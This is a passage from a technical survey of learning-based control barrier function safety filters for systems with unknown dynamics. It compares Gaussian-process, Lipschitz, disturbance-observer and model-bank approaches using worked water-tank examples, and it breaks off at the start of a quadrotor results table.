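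A Bayesian bound can also cover all states. *Learning-based Prescribed-Time Safety for Control of Unknown Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses such a bound in a method that keeps a system in its safe set, or returns it there, within a set time. The bound applies a multiplier to the standard deviation at the points of a fine grid and uses Lipschitz constants, instead of a kernel norm, to cover the gaps between them. For a tank with levels from 0 to 1, a grid parameter of 0.001 and a probability of 99%, the bound is 4.7 standard deviations plus a small term for the gaps.

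Treating d as a random draw from a Gaussian process and bounding its kernel norm are different assumptions. If d is a random draw and the controller measures it exactly at n levels, the expected value of yᵀK⁻¹y is n. The smallest norm of any function that fits the data therefore grows roughly as √n, reaching about 10 after a hundred measurements and eventually exceeding any fixed η. A typical draw from a squared-exponential process thus has infinite norm in that kernel's space. Papers nevertheless mix the two assumptions. Castañeda and colleagues introduce the regression by treating the unknown function as a sample from the process, then prove safety by assuming that its norm is bounded.

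### When the effect of the action is uncertain

So far only the inflow has been unknown. If the mass of a car is unknown, so is its response to the brakes, and the error in dh/dt depends on the action as well as the state. Castañeda and colleagues learn this error directly. It is a single number at each state and action, which is easier to learn than the full dynamics. It also has a known form, a part that doesn't depend on u plus a part proportional to u, and they build that form into the kernel. With one action, the kernel is

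k₀(x, x′) + k₁(x, x′)uu′

where k₀ and k₁ are ordinary kernels for the two parts. Write v for the vector (1, u). The mean is then b(x)ᵀv, which is linear in v, and the variance is vᵀΣ(x)v, which is quadratic. Both b and Σ come from the data. If f̃ and g̃ are the initial model, the barrier condition with its margin becomes

β√(vᵀΣ(x)v) ≤ ∇h·(f̃ + g̃u) + b(x)ᵀv + α(h)

The left side is the length of a vector that depends linearly on v, and the right side is linear in v, so this is a second-order cone constraint. With it, the filter is no longer a quadratic program, but it is still convex, and standard solvers can handle it in real time. Dhiman and colleagues derive the same kind of program using a Bayesian approach.

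In the tank at a level of 0.8, suppose the estimated inflow is 0.3 with an error bound of 0.3, and the pump's strength is uncertain by half. The condition is

√(0.3² + (0.5u)²) ≤ −0.1 − u

The filter now has to drain at a nominal rate of at least 0.49, compared with 0.4 when the pump's strength is known. If the uncertainty about the pump reaches 100%, no value of u meets the condition, because draining harder adds at least as much uncertainty as it adds expected drainage.

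Castañeda and colleagues simulated a car with unknown mass and unknown rolling resistance. The car started 100 metres behind another moving at 14 m/s, aimed for 24 m/s and had to keep a gap of 1.8 seconds. A conventional filter with the wrong model let the car get too close. Their filter started with no data and still kept the gap, partly because it occasionally braked just to learn how the car responds. Without this trial braking, the filter had no permitted action when the car approached the one in front.

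### Quadrotors, jet engines and the timing of actions

Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt (2017) developed an early barrier filter of this type for a quadrotor in *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates*. The method starts with a region in which the quadrotor is safe with high probability. The learning controller steers it towards uncertain states inside that region, and the region grows as data accumulate. A recursive form of the prediction keeps the computation fast enough for flight. Wang et al. tested the method in simulation.

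Jagtap, Pappas and Zamani (2020) object in *Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes* that this approach takes the barrier function as given, provides no formal guarantee for the resulting controller and does not suit systems with limited actions. They collect data first, then search for a barrier function that works for every residual within the error bound. A solver proposes coefficients that satisfy the conditions at a finite set of states, then looks for a state where they fail. If it finds one, it adds that state to the set and proposes new coefficients. The search may never end, but any function it accepts is valid. The model does not change once the controller is running.

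The example is a jet-engine model with two states, mass flow and pressure rise, and nine permitted actions between −2 and 2. From 35 noisy measurements, the method produced a controller that avoids the unsafe states with a probability of at least 0.9839. This guarantee holds for all time because the model's error is a fixed function, so a bound that is correct at every state stays correct.

Jagtap and colleagues got this figure from simulation rather than from the theorem, which uses a norm and an information gain that they say are hard to compute. They set the margin at 0.05 and used a million realisations to estimate how likely the model was to be that accurate. The simulation compared the model with the engine's actual equations, which an engineer would not have if the engine were truly unknown. The theorem, which has the same constants as the bound of Castañeda and colleagues, would have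 given a margin too large to use. For the same probability, the fitted kernels and 35 measurements, it requires a multiplier above 1,000 whatever the norm. The largest deviation was 0.036, so the margin would have exceeded 36, while the strongest action changes the pressure variable at a rate of only 2.

Dhiman and colleagues deal with a different gap between theory and practice, the time between one action and the next. Their self-triggered controller works out how long the present action will remain safe and acts again before that time is up. At the moment of choosing, the filter requires the barrier condition to hold with a surplus ζ. It then computes a Lipschitz constant L for the dynamics that holds with high probability, which limits how far the state can move. The action can stay in place for

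τ = (1/L) ln(1 + Lζ/((L + L_α)L_h‖dx/dt‖))

where L_α is the Lipschitz constant of α and L_h bounds the length of ∇h. In a tank where these constants are all 1, the level is rising at 0.5 and ζ is 0.05, the action is good for about 0.05 time units. With L = 100, the time falls to less than 0.001. This sensitivity matters, because in their simulated car the computed Lipschitz constant was orders of magnitude larger than a numerical estimate.

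In the same simulations, a car whose model started with a badly wrong wheelbase hit an obstacle when the filter used only the mean. When the filter added the margin for a 99% requirement, the car slowed down and turned away. In another run, a car that never updated its model got stuck in front of a gap between two obstacles, because the uncertainty left no safe way through. A car that updated its model every 40 steps drove through the gap.

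The guarantee applies to one interval at a time. If each of a hundred intervals is safe with a probability of at least 99%, the failure probabilities can add up to 100%, so these figures alone give no guarantee for the whole journey. The multiplier also grows when the action affects h only through its second or a higher derivative, because the relevant rate of change is then no longer normally distributed. Dhiman and colleagues use a general inequality for this case, which requires 9.9 standard deviations for 99%.

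### A steady push lies outside the space

Jagtap and colleagues justify the norm assumption by noting that the engine's equations are continuous, but continuity does not guarantee a bounded norm. Functions of finite norm can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely on a closed and bounded region, though their norms may have to grow without limit as the approximation improves.

With the squared-exponential kernel, even a nonzero constant residual violates the assumption. Every function in the kernel's space is analytic, so its values on any short interval determine it everywhere, and a function that is constant on an interval is constant on the whole line. Every function in the space also fades to zero far from the origin, as the individual kernels do, so the only constant function in the space is zero. A tank with an inflow of 0.3 at every level, the easiest case for the methods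 of the previous section, therefore violates the assumption for every η. So does a car of unknown mass, whose response to the brakes differs from the model's prediction by the same amount in every state.

The same argument rules out every polynomial except zero. The jet engine's equations are polynomials, and Jagtap and colleagues used a squared-exponential kernel, so their example does not meet the condition of their theorem and the proof does not cover it. The practical harm may be small, because a function that equals 0.3 at levels 0, 0.5 and 1 needs a norm of only 0.45, and the required norm grows slowly as the controller measures more levels.

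An easy remedy is to add a constant c² to the kernel. The space then contains the constants, and a constant inflow r has norm |r|/c. With c = 1, an inflow of 0.6 has a norm of 0.6. Adding the constant makes the deviation larger where there are no data, because the kernel now also allows for an unknown constant. Linear and quadratic terms can be added in the same way.

Alternatively, the engineer can treat such terms as unknown constants in known equations and leave only the rest to the Gaussian process. Kim, Iturrate and colleagues (2024) do this in *Safe robust adaptive control under both parametric and nonparametric uncertainty*. They combine the robust adaptive barrier function of Lopez and colleagues with a Gaussian-process barrier and give a condition under which the system is safe with a stated probability. In a simulation of a robot arm pressing on a partly unknown surface, the combined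 filter kept the contact force within its limits and was less cautious than the Gaussian-process barrier alone. This is expected, because a purely local model has to relearn a constant in each new region.

### Replacing data in real time

Cohen and Belta's general objections to Gaussian processes are that they can require heavy computation and usually give probabilistic guarantees. K gains a row and a column with every measurement, and inverting it from scratch takes a number of steps proportional to N³, so at a thousand measurements per second any computer soon falls behind.

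Gutierrez and Hoagg (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling*, answer both objections. Their model always contains a fixed number p of measurements, 100 in the examples. Half cover the region around the current state, and the other half preserve what the controller has learned elsewhere. When a new measurement arrives, the algorithm moves the local measurement with the least influence on the current prediction to the other group. It then deletes the measurement in that group that is most similar to the rest of the data, since it adds the least information. A recursive formula updates the inverse in a number of steps proportional to p² instead of p³.

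Their error bound involves no probability. It assumes that each measurement error is at most ρ, and the multiplier is

√(η² − yᵀ(K + ρ²I)⁻¹y + p)

Without the noise terms, this is the formula used above for the tank. The p under the root makes up for the noise and is harmless only when η² is much larger than p. *Learning-based Parameterized Barrier Function for Safety-Critical Control of Unknown Systems* (2024) also uses a deterministic bound but compensates for the error by adjusting the safe set itself.

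In one simulation, a pendulum had to stay within 45 degrees of upright while following a target that swung to 99% of that limit. The friction and spring forces were unknown. Gutierrez and Hoagg set η to 100 and updated both the model and the action a thousand times a second. The initial error bound on the angular acceleration was about 1,005 rad/s², although the true residual at the limit, with the pendulum at rest, is about 50 rad/s². With the updated model and bound, the pendulum followed its target closely. With the initial bound, it stayed safe but fell short of the target near the limits. In a second simulation, a wheeled robot on a 30-degree slope drove between four obstacles. With the initial bound, the filter intervened constantly, which hurt the robot's performance.

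These results show the value of shrinking e during operation, but they depend on a norm bound of 100 that Gutierrez and Hoagg simply chose. The pendulum's residual contains terms in the angle and its cube, so no finite bound is correct for their squared-exponential kernel. The actual error still stayed within the computed error throughout both simulations, probably because a bound of 100 left a large margin.

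## Assuming a known Lipschitz bound

A Lipschitz bound L restricts the unknown dynamics less than a kernel norm bound does, because it limits only how fast the residual can change between states. A constant residual satisfies it with L = 0, and every polynomial satisfies it for some L on a bounded set of states. The assumption therefore holds for the steady inflow and the pendulum's cubic term, which both violated the kernel assumption.

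L also has a physical meaning. For a car's resistance, it is the most the force can change for each extra metre per second of speed. In the tank, L = 2 means the inflow changes by at most 0.02 when the level changes by 0.01. An engineer who cannot estimate a kernel norm may still be able to judge whether a value of L is reasonable. Fiedler and colleagues replaced the norm with L in a method for tuning controllers safely.

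### Error cones

Suppose the controller has measured the inflow exactly at several levels xᵢ and found the values dᵢ. Each measurement limits the inflow at every other level:

dᵢ − L|x − xᵢ| ≤ d(x) ≤ dᵢ + L|x − xᵢ|

On a graph of inflow against level, these limits are straight lines of slope L and −L through the measured point. They enclose a cone on each side of it, and the true function must lie where the cones of all the measurements overlap. The best estimate at any level is the middle of the overlap, and the error bound e is half its height. This bound is deterministic, and it cannot be tightened without a further assumption, because the upper edge of the overlap is itself a function that fits every measurement and respects L.

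The table gives the result for the tank at a level of 0.8, again with exact measurements of 0.3.

| Measured levels | L | Largest possible inflow | Limit on u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3.3 | −3.1 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 10 | 1.3 | −1.1 |

The weaker assumption gives wider bounds. In the previous section, a kernel norm of 5 implied a slope of at most 16.7, and with the two measurements, the inflow at 0.8 could be at most 1.28. Assuming only L = 16.7, the same measurements give a limit of 1.97, because the cones allow sharp corners that the kernel rules out.

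A large L matters less while the system is running, because the filter needs the inflow only at the present level. Suppose the second pipe opens gradually between levels 0.89 and 0.91, which requires an L of at least 15. If the level moves at a rate of at most 0.5 and the controller measures the inflow 100 times per time unit, the latest reading was taken at most 0.005 from the present level. With L = 15, the inflow can exceed that reading by at most 0.075, so a filter that adds this margin to the reading stays correct while the pipe opens.

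Noise of at most ρ widens every cone by ρ in both directions. With ρ = 0.05 and L = 2, the single reading of 0.3 at level 0.5 allows an inflow of up to 0.95 at level 0.8. Repeating a measurement helps less than it would with a statistical model, because the noise doesn't average out. Ten readings at one level narrow the interval there from 0.1 to 0.06 if they span a range of 0.04, but don't narrow it at all if they are identical.

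### When the pump's strength is also unknown

If the effect of the action is uncertain, a measurement shows only the combined effect of the inflow and the pump. Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Data-Driven Control Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems with Actuation Uncertainty*, build a filter that works with these sums directly. Let f̃ and g̃ be the errors in the model's f and g, and let Fᵢ be the gap between the measured and predicted rates of change at state xᵢ under action uᵢ. If f̃ and g̃ have known Lipschitz bounds L_f and L_g, then at any other state x

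‖f̃(x) + g̃(x)uᵢ − Fᵢ‖ ≤ (L_f + L_g‖uᵢ‖)‖x − xᵢ‖

This is an error cone whose slope grows with the size of the action. The filter returns the action closest to the desired one, subject to meeting the barrier condition for every pair of f̃ and g̃ that satisfies these inequalities for all the data. Taylor and colleagues show that this problem, which has infinitely many constraints, reduces to a second-order cone program, the same type that Castañeda and colleagues solve.

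In the tank, suppose L_f = 2, L_g = 1 and the controller has two measurements at a level of 0.75. The level rose at 0.3 with the pump off (u = 0) and fell at 0.5 with u = −1. At a level of 0.8, the rate is then at most 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 with the pump off and at most −0.5 + 0.15 = −0.35 with u = −1. Because the rate depends linearly on u, interpolating between these two bounds gives a bound for the actions in between. The barrier condition requires a rate of at most 0.2, which is guaranteed for any u of −0.27 or below.

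The data need not determine the pump's strength. With only the measurement at u = −1, the filter could permit −1 but could not verify that any other action is safe. With only the pump-off measurement, it could permit no action, because a rate of 0.4 is too high and the pump's effect would be unknown. In general, Taylor and colleagues prove that for m control inputs, data from m + 1 suitably different actions are enough to keep the uncertainty finite at every state. A permitted action then exists unless the data are consistent with a case in which no action affects h and h falls too fast by itself.

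Two of their assumptions are demanding, namely that actions may be arbitrarily large and that h is a valid barrier function for the true system, which the engineer doesn't know. But L_f and L_g describe only the model's error, so a better model reduces them before any data arrive. Taylor and colleagues conclude from simulations of an inverted pendulum that the method performs well if the data cover the states densely and include actions that vary in the directions that matter.

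### Learning from a single run

After an unexpected failure, a controller may have no usable model and only the few measurements it has taken since. *Safety-Constrained Learning and Control using Scarce Data and Reciprocal Barriers* (Verginis, Djeumou and Topcu, 2021) presents a method for this situation. It applies to systems such as robots, where the action affects acceleration and the safe set limits position.

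The method keeps separate intervals for f and g. Suppose that in the tank the inflow lies between 0 and 1 and the pump's strength between 0.5 and 1.5. If the level falls at 0.2 when u = −1, the strength exceeds the inflow by 0.2, so the inflow must be at least 0.3 and the strength at most 1.2. Cones extend these intervals to other states, and the algorithm goes through the data repeatedly until no interval shrinks.

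Using separate intervals for the inflow and the strength loses information. An inflow of 1 and a strength of 0.5 are each still possible, but together they would make the level rise at a rate of 0.5 under the same action that lowered it at a rate of 0.2. The method of Taylor and colleagues avoids this by keeping the link between inflow and strength.

Verginis and colleagues can accept the loss because their controller uses a reciprocal barrier instead of checking the barrier condition against the worst case. A reciprocal barrier is a function, such as 1/h, that grows without limit as h approaches zero. Within a band near the boundary, the controller pushes the system back, and the push grows with the slope of this function until it outweighs any finite f. The controller therefore needs only an estimate of g, to determine which way to push, and it solves no optimisation problem.

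The proof requires this estimate to be accurate enough by the time the system enters the band. The error in each entry of g is at most the width of its interval at the last measurement, plus terms that grow with L, the system's speed and the time since that measurement. Frequent measurements shrink only the added terms. The interval may stay wide if the controller repeats the same action, as in the tank. The first estimate of g is random, so a system that starts near the boundary may have no guarantee. The theory also sets no limit on how hard the actuators may have to push.

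### From sampled states to a whole region

A Lipschitz bound is also useful before operation, when an engineer must find a barrier function without equations for the dynamics. A common approach is to train a neural network on recorded state transitions. The network may satisfy the barrier condition at every recorded state and still violate it between them.

Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, set out the standard remedy. Let q(x) be the amount by which the condition fails at x, so that a negative value means it holds with room to spare. If q has Lipschitz bound L and every state in the region lies within a distance r of a sample, then

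q(xᵢ) ≤ −Lr at every sample implies q(x) ≤ 0 in the whole region

For a region from 0 to 1 with samples 0.1 apart, r is 0.05, so with L = 2 the condition must hold at each sample with a margin of 0.1. If the samples form a grid, meeting this margin guarantees that the condition holds throughout the region. Random samples may leave a gap, so the result then holds only with a stated confidence.

The number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension, since covering n dimensions to within r takes on the order of (1/r)ⁿ samples. At a spacing of 0.1, one dimension needs about 10 samples and six need a million. A quadrotor has twelve state variables, for its position, orientation and their rates of change, so it would need 10¹² samples. Collecting them at a thousand per second would take more than 30 years, and halving the spacing would multiply the number of samples by 4,096. Someone also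 has to start the system at each grid point, including the dangerous ones, so Samari and colleagues consider these methods suited mainly to simulators.

Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, reduce the amount of data needed by dividing the region into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, with a sample at each corner. The barrier function is linear on each triangle. Its condition must hold at the corners with a margin of bLc, where b limits the slope of the barrier, L is the known bound for the dynamics and c is the largest distance between two corners of the triangle. This distance includes the difference between the actions taken there, so neighbouring samples should use similar actions. Triangles can be large where the margin is ample and small near the edge of the safe set. Strong and colleagues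 demonstrate the method on two-dimensional systems and say that it requires less dense data than a uniform covering, but it doesn't remove the exponential growth.

Other knowledge about a system's structure can replace L. In a monotone system, two trajectories that start in a certain order stay in that order, so a few extreme trajectories can bound all those between them. Samari and colleagues report that one method using this property needed far less data than methods based on L. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) applies the property to k-inductive certificates, a more permissive kind of barrier.

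*k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also avoids L, by assuming a complete list of the terms that may appear in the equations. Its certificate B is low in safe states and high in unsafe ones, the reverse of h. An ordinary certificate of this kind must never increase, but a k-inductive one may rise by up to ε in a single step, as long as it is no higher after k steps than at the start. Unsafe states must have values above (k − 1)ε, so the system cannot reach them during these temporary rises.

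In their main example, with two state variables and six listed terms, one noise-free run of seven states was enough to reconstruct the equations. A grid with a spacing of 0.1 over the same region would need about 1,600 samples. The researchers trained a small network on points from the reconstructed model, and a solver searched the whole region for violations. It found one at first, but none after retraining, with k = 2 and ε = 0.1. The same function failed the ordinary condition. The method needs less data only because the engineer lists the possible terms in advance, so the result depends on how well the engineer knows them, as with the function F earlier.

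Samari and colleagues describe a 2022 method that combined k-inductive certificates with Lipschitz bounds and random samples. If one step can increase the distance between two states by a factor of L, then k steps can increase it by a factor of Lᵏ, so the method needs more samples, spaced correspondingly closer together.

### Three assumptions that are easy to confuse

Papers on safe control use "Lipschitz" for conditions of very different strength. It is also easy to mistake a limit on change across states for a limit on change over time.

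| Assumption | What it provides | What violates it in the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz continuity | A unique trajectory from each starting state, at least for a short time | An inflow that jumps when the level passes 0.9 |
| A known L over the whole region | An error bound away from the measured states | An inflow that changes faster than L between two measured levels |
| A bounded rate of change in time | A limit on how fast old measurements become outdated | A valve that someone suddenly opens |

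Local Lipschitz continuity means that a finite Lipschitz constant L exists near each state. Without it, the equations may not determine what happens next. For example, a system with dx/dt = √x that starts at zero can stay there or begin to rise at any moment. On a closed and bounded region, local Lipschitz continuity guarantees a single L for the whole region but does not determine its size. Verginis and colleagues say in their introduction that they assume only local Lipschitz continuity, but their theorem also needs known upper bounds on the constants. Taylor and colleagues state local Lipschitz continuity and the known bound as separate assumptions, and they require their L to hold for all states. An error in the model of a car's quadratic air resistance violates that requirement, although a finite L exists for any limited range of speeds.

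*Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* uses "Lipschitz bound" differently again. Its bound limits how much h can differ between the real system and the reference model, given the distance between them. This bound is much easier to know because the engineer chose h.

These bounds limit how much the dynamics vary with the state, but not how much they vary over time. If the inflow is the same at every level, L = 0 is correct and one exact measurement of 0.3 leaves no uncertainty. If someone then opens a valve and the inflow becomes 0.6, L = 0 is still correct at every moment, but the filter keeps using 0.3 with no margin. Verginis and colleagues offer their method for systems that have changed abruptly, but their f and g depend only on the state, so the controller must discard all data from before the change, which requires knowing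 when it happened.

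## Assuming slow drift or a known list of regimes

A safety filter needs the residual only at the current state and time, so old measurements matter only if they help estimate that value. Once someone opens a valve in the tank, measurements from before the change make the estimate worse. A controller that tracks only the current value needs no kernel or list of possible terms, and it has little old information to discard when the dynamics change.

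In return, the engineer has to limit how the residual changes over time, through either a maximum rate or a list of possible regimes.

### Disturbance observers

A disturbance observer treats the whole mismatch as an unknown force d(t) and infers it from the way the system moves. For the tank, with dx/dt = d(t) + u, the observer is

d̂ = z + λx, with dz/dt = −λ(u + d̂)

The extra variable z spares the controller from differentiating the measured level. Together the two equations give dd̂/dt = λ(d − d̂), so the estimate moves towards the true inflow at a speed set by the gain λ. If the inflow changes at a rate of at most ω and the first estimate is wrong by at most e₀, the error at time t is at most

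e₀exp(−λt) + (ω/λ)(1 − exp(−λt))

With e₀ = 0.3, λ = 10 and ω = 0.1, this bound falls to 0.012 after half a time unit and settles at 0.01. The filter can then let the level rise to 0.99, whereas a fixed margin of 0.3 held it at 0.7.

In *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems*, Fikri (2026) proves a bound of this form for linear systems and adds a term for model errors known only by their maximum size. The observer's disturbance estimate includes part of these errors, and a higher gain does not help. In simulations of a two-wheeled balancing robot, the filter kept the robot safe in all 16 extreme combinations of model errors. It needed up to 1.173 N·m of torque, just under the motor's limit of 1.18 N·m. The proofs do not cover measurement noise, the time between samples or errors in actuator strength.

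Wang and Xu (2022), in *Disturbance Observer-based Robust Control Barrier Functions*, use the error bound differently. They show that the composite function βh − ½‖d̂ − d‖², which resembles the H of Taylor and Ames, stays positive if it starts positive. The system therefore remains where h is at least ‖d̂ − d‖²/(2β), a region that expands towards the full safe set as the estimate improves. Suppose the tank starts at level 0.5 with inflow 0.3 and an estimate of zero. With the same λ and ω, and β = 0.1, a constant margin of about 0.011 is enough from the start, because the initial value of h makes up for the initial error.

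Other versions differ mainly in what they estimate. *Robust Safe Control Synthesis with Disturbance Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2022) estimates the disturbance's effect on dh/dt, which is a single number regardless of how many states the system has. *Disturbance Observer-Parameterized Control Barrier Function with Adaptive Safety Bounds* (2024) makes the estimate a parameter of the barrier function itself and explicitly assumes that the disturbance varies slowly.

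A valve that opens suddenly breaks this assumption. If the inflow jumps from 0.3 to 0.6 when the level has settled at 0.99, the true error becomes 0.3 while the computed bound stays at 0.01. The level peaks at about 1.013 before the observer's estimate catches up. A higher gain shortens this lag but amplifies noise. With λ = 10, an error of 0.005 in the measured level shifts the estimate by 0.05, which is five times the margin.

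### Estimating the force from the latest interval

Zhao, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Robust Quadratic Programs using Control Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, use an estimator of the kind found in L1 adaptive control, a family of methods that combine very fast estimation with a filter on the control signal. The controller runs a copy of the model alongside the real system. Every T seconds it compares the two states and works out which constant force would explain the gap x̃ between them:

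d̂ = −a x̃/(exp(aT) − 1)

Here a is a positive constant, and for small T the estimate is close to −x̃/T. After the first interval, the error is at most

√n(2T(l_t + l_dφ) + (1 − exp(−aT))θ)

where n is the number of states, l_t limits how fast the mismatch changes with time, l_d is its Lipschitz bound across states, φ is the greatest speed of the state and θ is the largest possible mismatch. The engineer must know l_t, l_d and a bound on the mismatch at one state. But for small T the whole expression is nearly proportional to T, so faster sampling can make up for cautious values.

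In a cruise-control simulation, Zhao and colleagues added a disturbance of up to 0.2 g that reversed direction every 0.05 s. With l_t and l_d set to twice the necessary values, the error bound was 2.98 m/s² for T = 10 ms and 0.298 m/s² for T = 1 ms. The car could brake at 0.4 g, or 3.9 m/s², so at T = 10 ms the controller would have reserved about three quarters of the braking power to allow for estimation error.

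Each estimate depends only on the latest interval, because the correction cancels the gap from the previous interval. If the force jumps and then varies slowly again, the error bound is valid again within two intervals, which is 2 ms for the faster estimator. This is an advantage over methods that average over a long history. However, the analysis assumes exact measurements. An error of 0.01 m/s in the measured speed changes an estimate over 1 ms by about 10 m/s². L1 controllers use a low-pass filter to remove such fluctuations, but the filter brings back some of the delay.

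All these estimators have trouble when the strength of the actuators is unknown. Suppose the tank's pump is half as strong as the model assumes. When the filter changes u from 0 to −0.4, the level falls more slowly than predicted, as if the inflow had risen by 0.2 at that instant. The apparent disturbance therefore jumps whenever the action does, even if the inflow is constant. *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Uncertainty Estimation* (Das, Wei and Burdick, 2023) gives an estimator with error bounds for uncertainty that may depend on the action, and demonstrates it in simulations of cruise control and of a multirotor avoiding obstacles.

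Michel, de Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Based Computations of Recursive Control Barrier Function*, do without a model of the dynamics. They use an ultra-local model, a description that only has to be right for a short time:

dy/dt ≈ F(t) + βu

The output y is the quantity the filter must keep above a limit, β scales the action, and F contains everything else. The controller differentiates y numerically to estimate F. It sets its margin from recent residuals, the gaps between measured and predicted dy/dt. In the simplest version, the margin is the absolute value of their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation over a sliding window. Two other versions also widen the margin near the limit.

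Michel and colleagues found that the way β was chosen affected safety. They simulated a system whose true β varied between 0.36 and 2.36 while the target for its output dipped below the limit of 0.4. When a single estimator adjusted F and β together, some settings let the output fall 0.3 below the limit. They also ran five fixed values of β in parallel, computed a safe action for each and selected one by a score based on control effort, margin size and how much the action and β would change. This kept the output above the limit with either of the margins that widen near it. With the purely statistical margin, the output still crossed the limit by up to 0.0004.

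These are simulations of simple systems, and the paper leaves formal guarantees to future work. A guarantee would need an assumption about how fast F can change, since past residuals do not limit the next one.

### Giving old data less weight

A Gaussian process can also adapt to drift if it gradually gives older measurements less weight. *Real-Time Adaptive Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes in High-Order Uncertain Models* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the weight of each measurement by a factor φ below 1 at every step. With φ = 0.95, a measurement keeps 36% of its weight after 20 steps and 0.6% after 100. The model also keeps a fixed number of recent measurements and summarises them with a smaller set of representative points, so each update is fast.

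The simulations used a seven-joint robot arm whose dynamics were entirely unknown to the controller. The arm first moved along one axis and then switched to another. The model with forgetting had a mean squared error of 0.59, compared with 1.48 for a similar model without forgetting and 6.60 for a Gaussian process trained beforehand. It trained in 6 ms, compared with 87 ms for an established online method. In simulations with moving obstacles, the established method led to frequent collisions and the new method led to none. The new method also kept a real arm at least 7 cm from the edge of the unsafe area.

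Switching axes took the arm to states it had not visited before, but the arm's physics stayed the same. The comparison therefore shows that old data can bias predictions in a new region, which is only indirect evidence about changing dynamics. The safety theorem doesn't cover changing dynamics either. It assumes that the residual is a fixed function of state and action with a bounded kernel norm, and it uses the multiplier that Castañeda and colleagues took from the 2010 theorem. That multiplier gives no error bound if the function drifts.

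### One residual for each known regime

Some systems switch between a few kinds of behaviour, such as a car that drives from asphalt onto gravel. *Learning Piecewise Residuals of Control Barrier Functions for Safety of Switching Systems* (Aali and Liu, 2024) divides the states into regions that don't overlap and trains a separate Gaussian process for each. In the tank whose second pipe opens at a level of 0.9, one process would cover the levels below 0.9 and another the levels above. Each would learn a constant inflow, so neither would have to fit the jump at 0.9, which a function with a bounded kernel norm can't have.

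In the paper's simulation, a car had to follow another at a gap of 1.6 seconds while crossing two road surfaces. The second surface had more resistance and halved the effect of the wheel force. A filter with a single Gaussian process for both surfaces let the car come too close after about 15 seconds. A filter with one process per surface kept the gap throughout.

The method works only if the regime boundaries are known and there is data from every regime. Aali and Liu collected the data in repeated runs, each of which could continue until the car became unsafe or the filter had no permitted action. That is acceptable in a simulator, but on a real road the car would have no safety guarantee during the learning phase. Because the state determines the regime, the method also can't handle an unannounced change such as sudden rain on the same stretch of road.

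### Choosing among a bank of models

*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced Look-Back Adaptive Control Barrier Functions, which remove the need to know when or where a regime begins. The engineer supplies a bank of candidate models, such as one for each combination of wind, drag and payload on a grid. The controller repeats three operations at every step.

1. Each model predicts the present state from the previous state and action, and the controller records the squared error.
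2. The controller adds up each model's errors over the last W steps. It retains every model whose total is within a tolerance η of the lowest total.
3. The filter returns the action closest to the desired one that meets the barrier condition for every retained model.

Because of the window, measurements from before a change have no influence once W steps have passed. A model that was ruled out can therefore be readmitted, whereas the robust adaptive method of Lopez and colleagues never readmits a parameter value it has ruled out. Updating a total only requires adding the newest error and subtracting the oldest, so a longer window takes no more computation.

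Suppose the tank's bank contains inflows of 0.3 and 0.6, the controller measures the level every 0.1 time units without noise, and W is 5. A model with the wrong inflow has a squared error of 0.0009 per step. When the inflow jumps from 0.3 to 0.6, the 0.6 model fits best after three steps, so a filter with η = 0 uses the wrong inflow until then. With η = 0.003, the filter includes both models one step after the jump and guards against the higher inflow. With η = 0.0045 or more, it never drops the 0.6 model, so the jump poses no danger, but the filter always has to drain as if the inflow were 0.6.

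The tolerance η sets how many models the filter accounts for, from only the best-fitting one to the whole bank. A longer window W averages out more noise but responds more slowly to a change. Whatever the values of W and η, the filter cannot detect a change before it affects the measurements.

### Conditions for the guarantee

The safety theorem has two assumptions. The first is that, at every step, at least one model in the bank is as pessimistic as the truth or more so, meaning that it predicts a barrier value no higher than the true one for every available action. The true model need not be in the bank. If only the inflow is unknown, any model with a higher inflow than the true one satisfies this assumption. If the pump's strength is also uncertain, the assumption is harder to satisfy, because assuming a weak pump is pessimistic when draining but optimistic when filling. With actions between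 −1 and 1, a model whose pump strength is wrong by 0.1 must have an inflow at least 0.1 above the true one.

The second assumption is that a change of regime does not by itself make any intermediate function of a high-order barrier negative. This could happen because these functions depend on the dynamics. For example, a boat may be approaching rocks at an acceptable speed when the current reverses and carries it towards them. Its position is still safe, but its speed over the ground may now be too high for the barrier condition. In the tank, the action affects dh/dt directly, so there are no intermediate functions and the assumption always holds.

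The theorem also requires that η be large enough to retain the pessimistic model, and that at every step some available action satisfy the barrier condition for all retained models. If all the conditions hold and the system starts safely, it stays safe. AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that such an η exists, since a sufficiently large value retains the whole bank. They can't give the smallest value that works, because it depends on which model is pessimistic enough, and the controller doesn't know that. They therefore chose η empirically.

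The choice matters because a pessimistic model often fits the data worse than an optimistic one. If the true inflow is 0.58 and the bank contains 0.5 and 0.7, a filter with η = 0 selects 0.5 and discards 0.7, the only model that would keep the tank safe. The filter also only compares models with each other, so it always keeps the best one, however poorly it predicts. If a pipe burst and the inflow rose to 2, the filter would use the highest inflow in its bank.

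### Simulated flights through changing wind

AL-Sunni and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. It had to descend through five gates, each a 0.84-metre gap between obstacles, while a sideways wind reversed abruptly three times. An unknown payload raised its mass by 30%. The bank held 11,341 models covering wind, drag and payload, and the window was 5 steps, or 0.1 seconds. They tested each filter from the same 26 random starting positions.

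| Filter | Safe | Reached the goal | Both | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given the true parameters | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47.2 |
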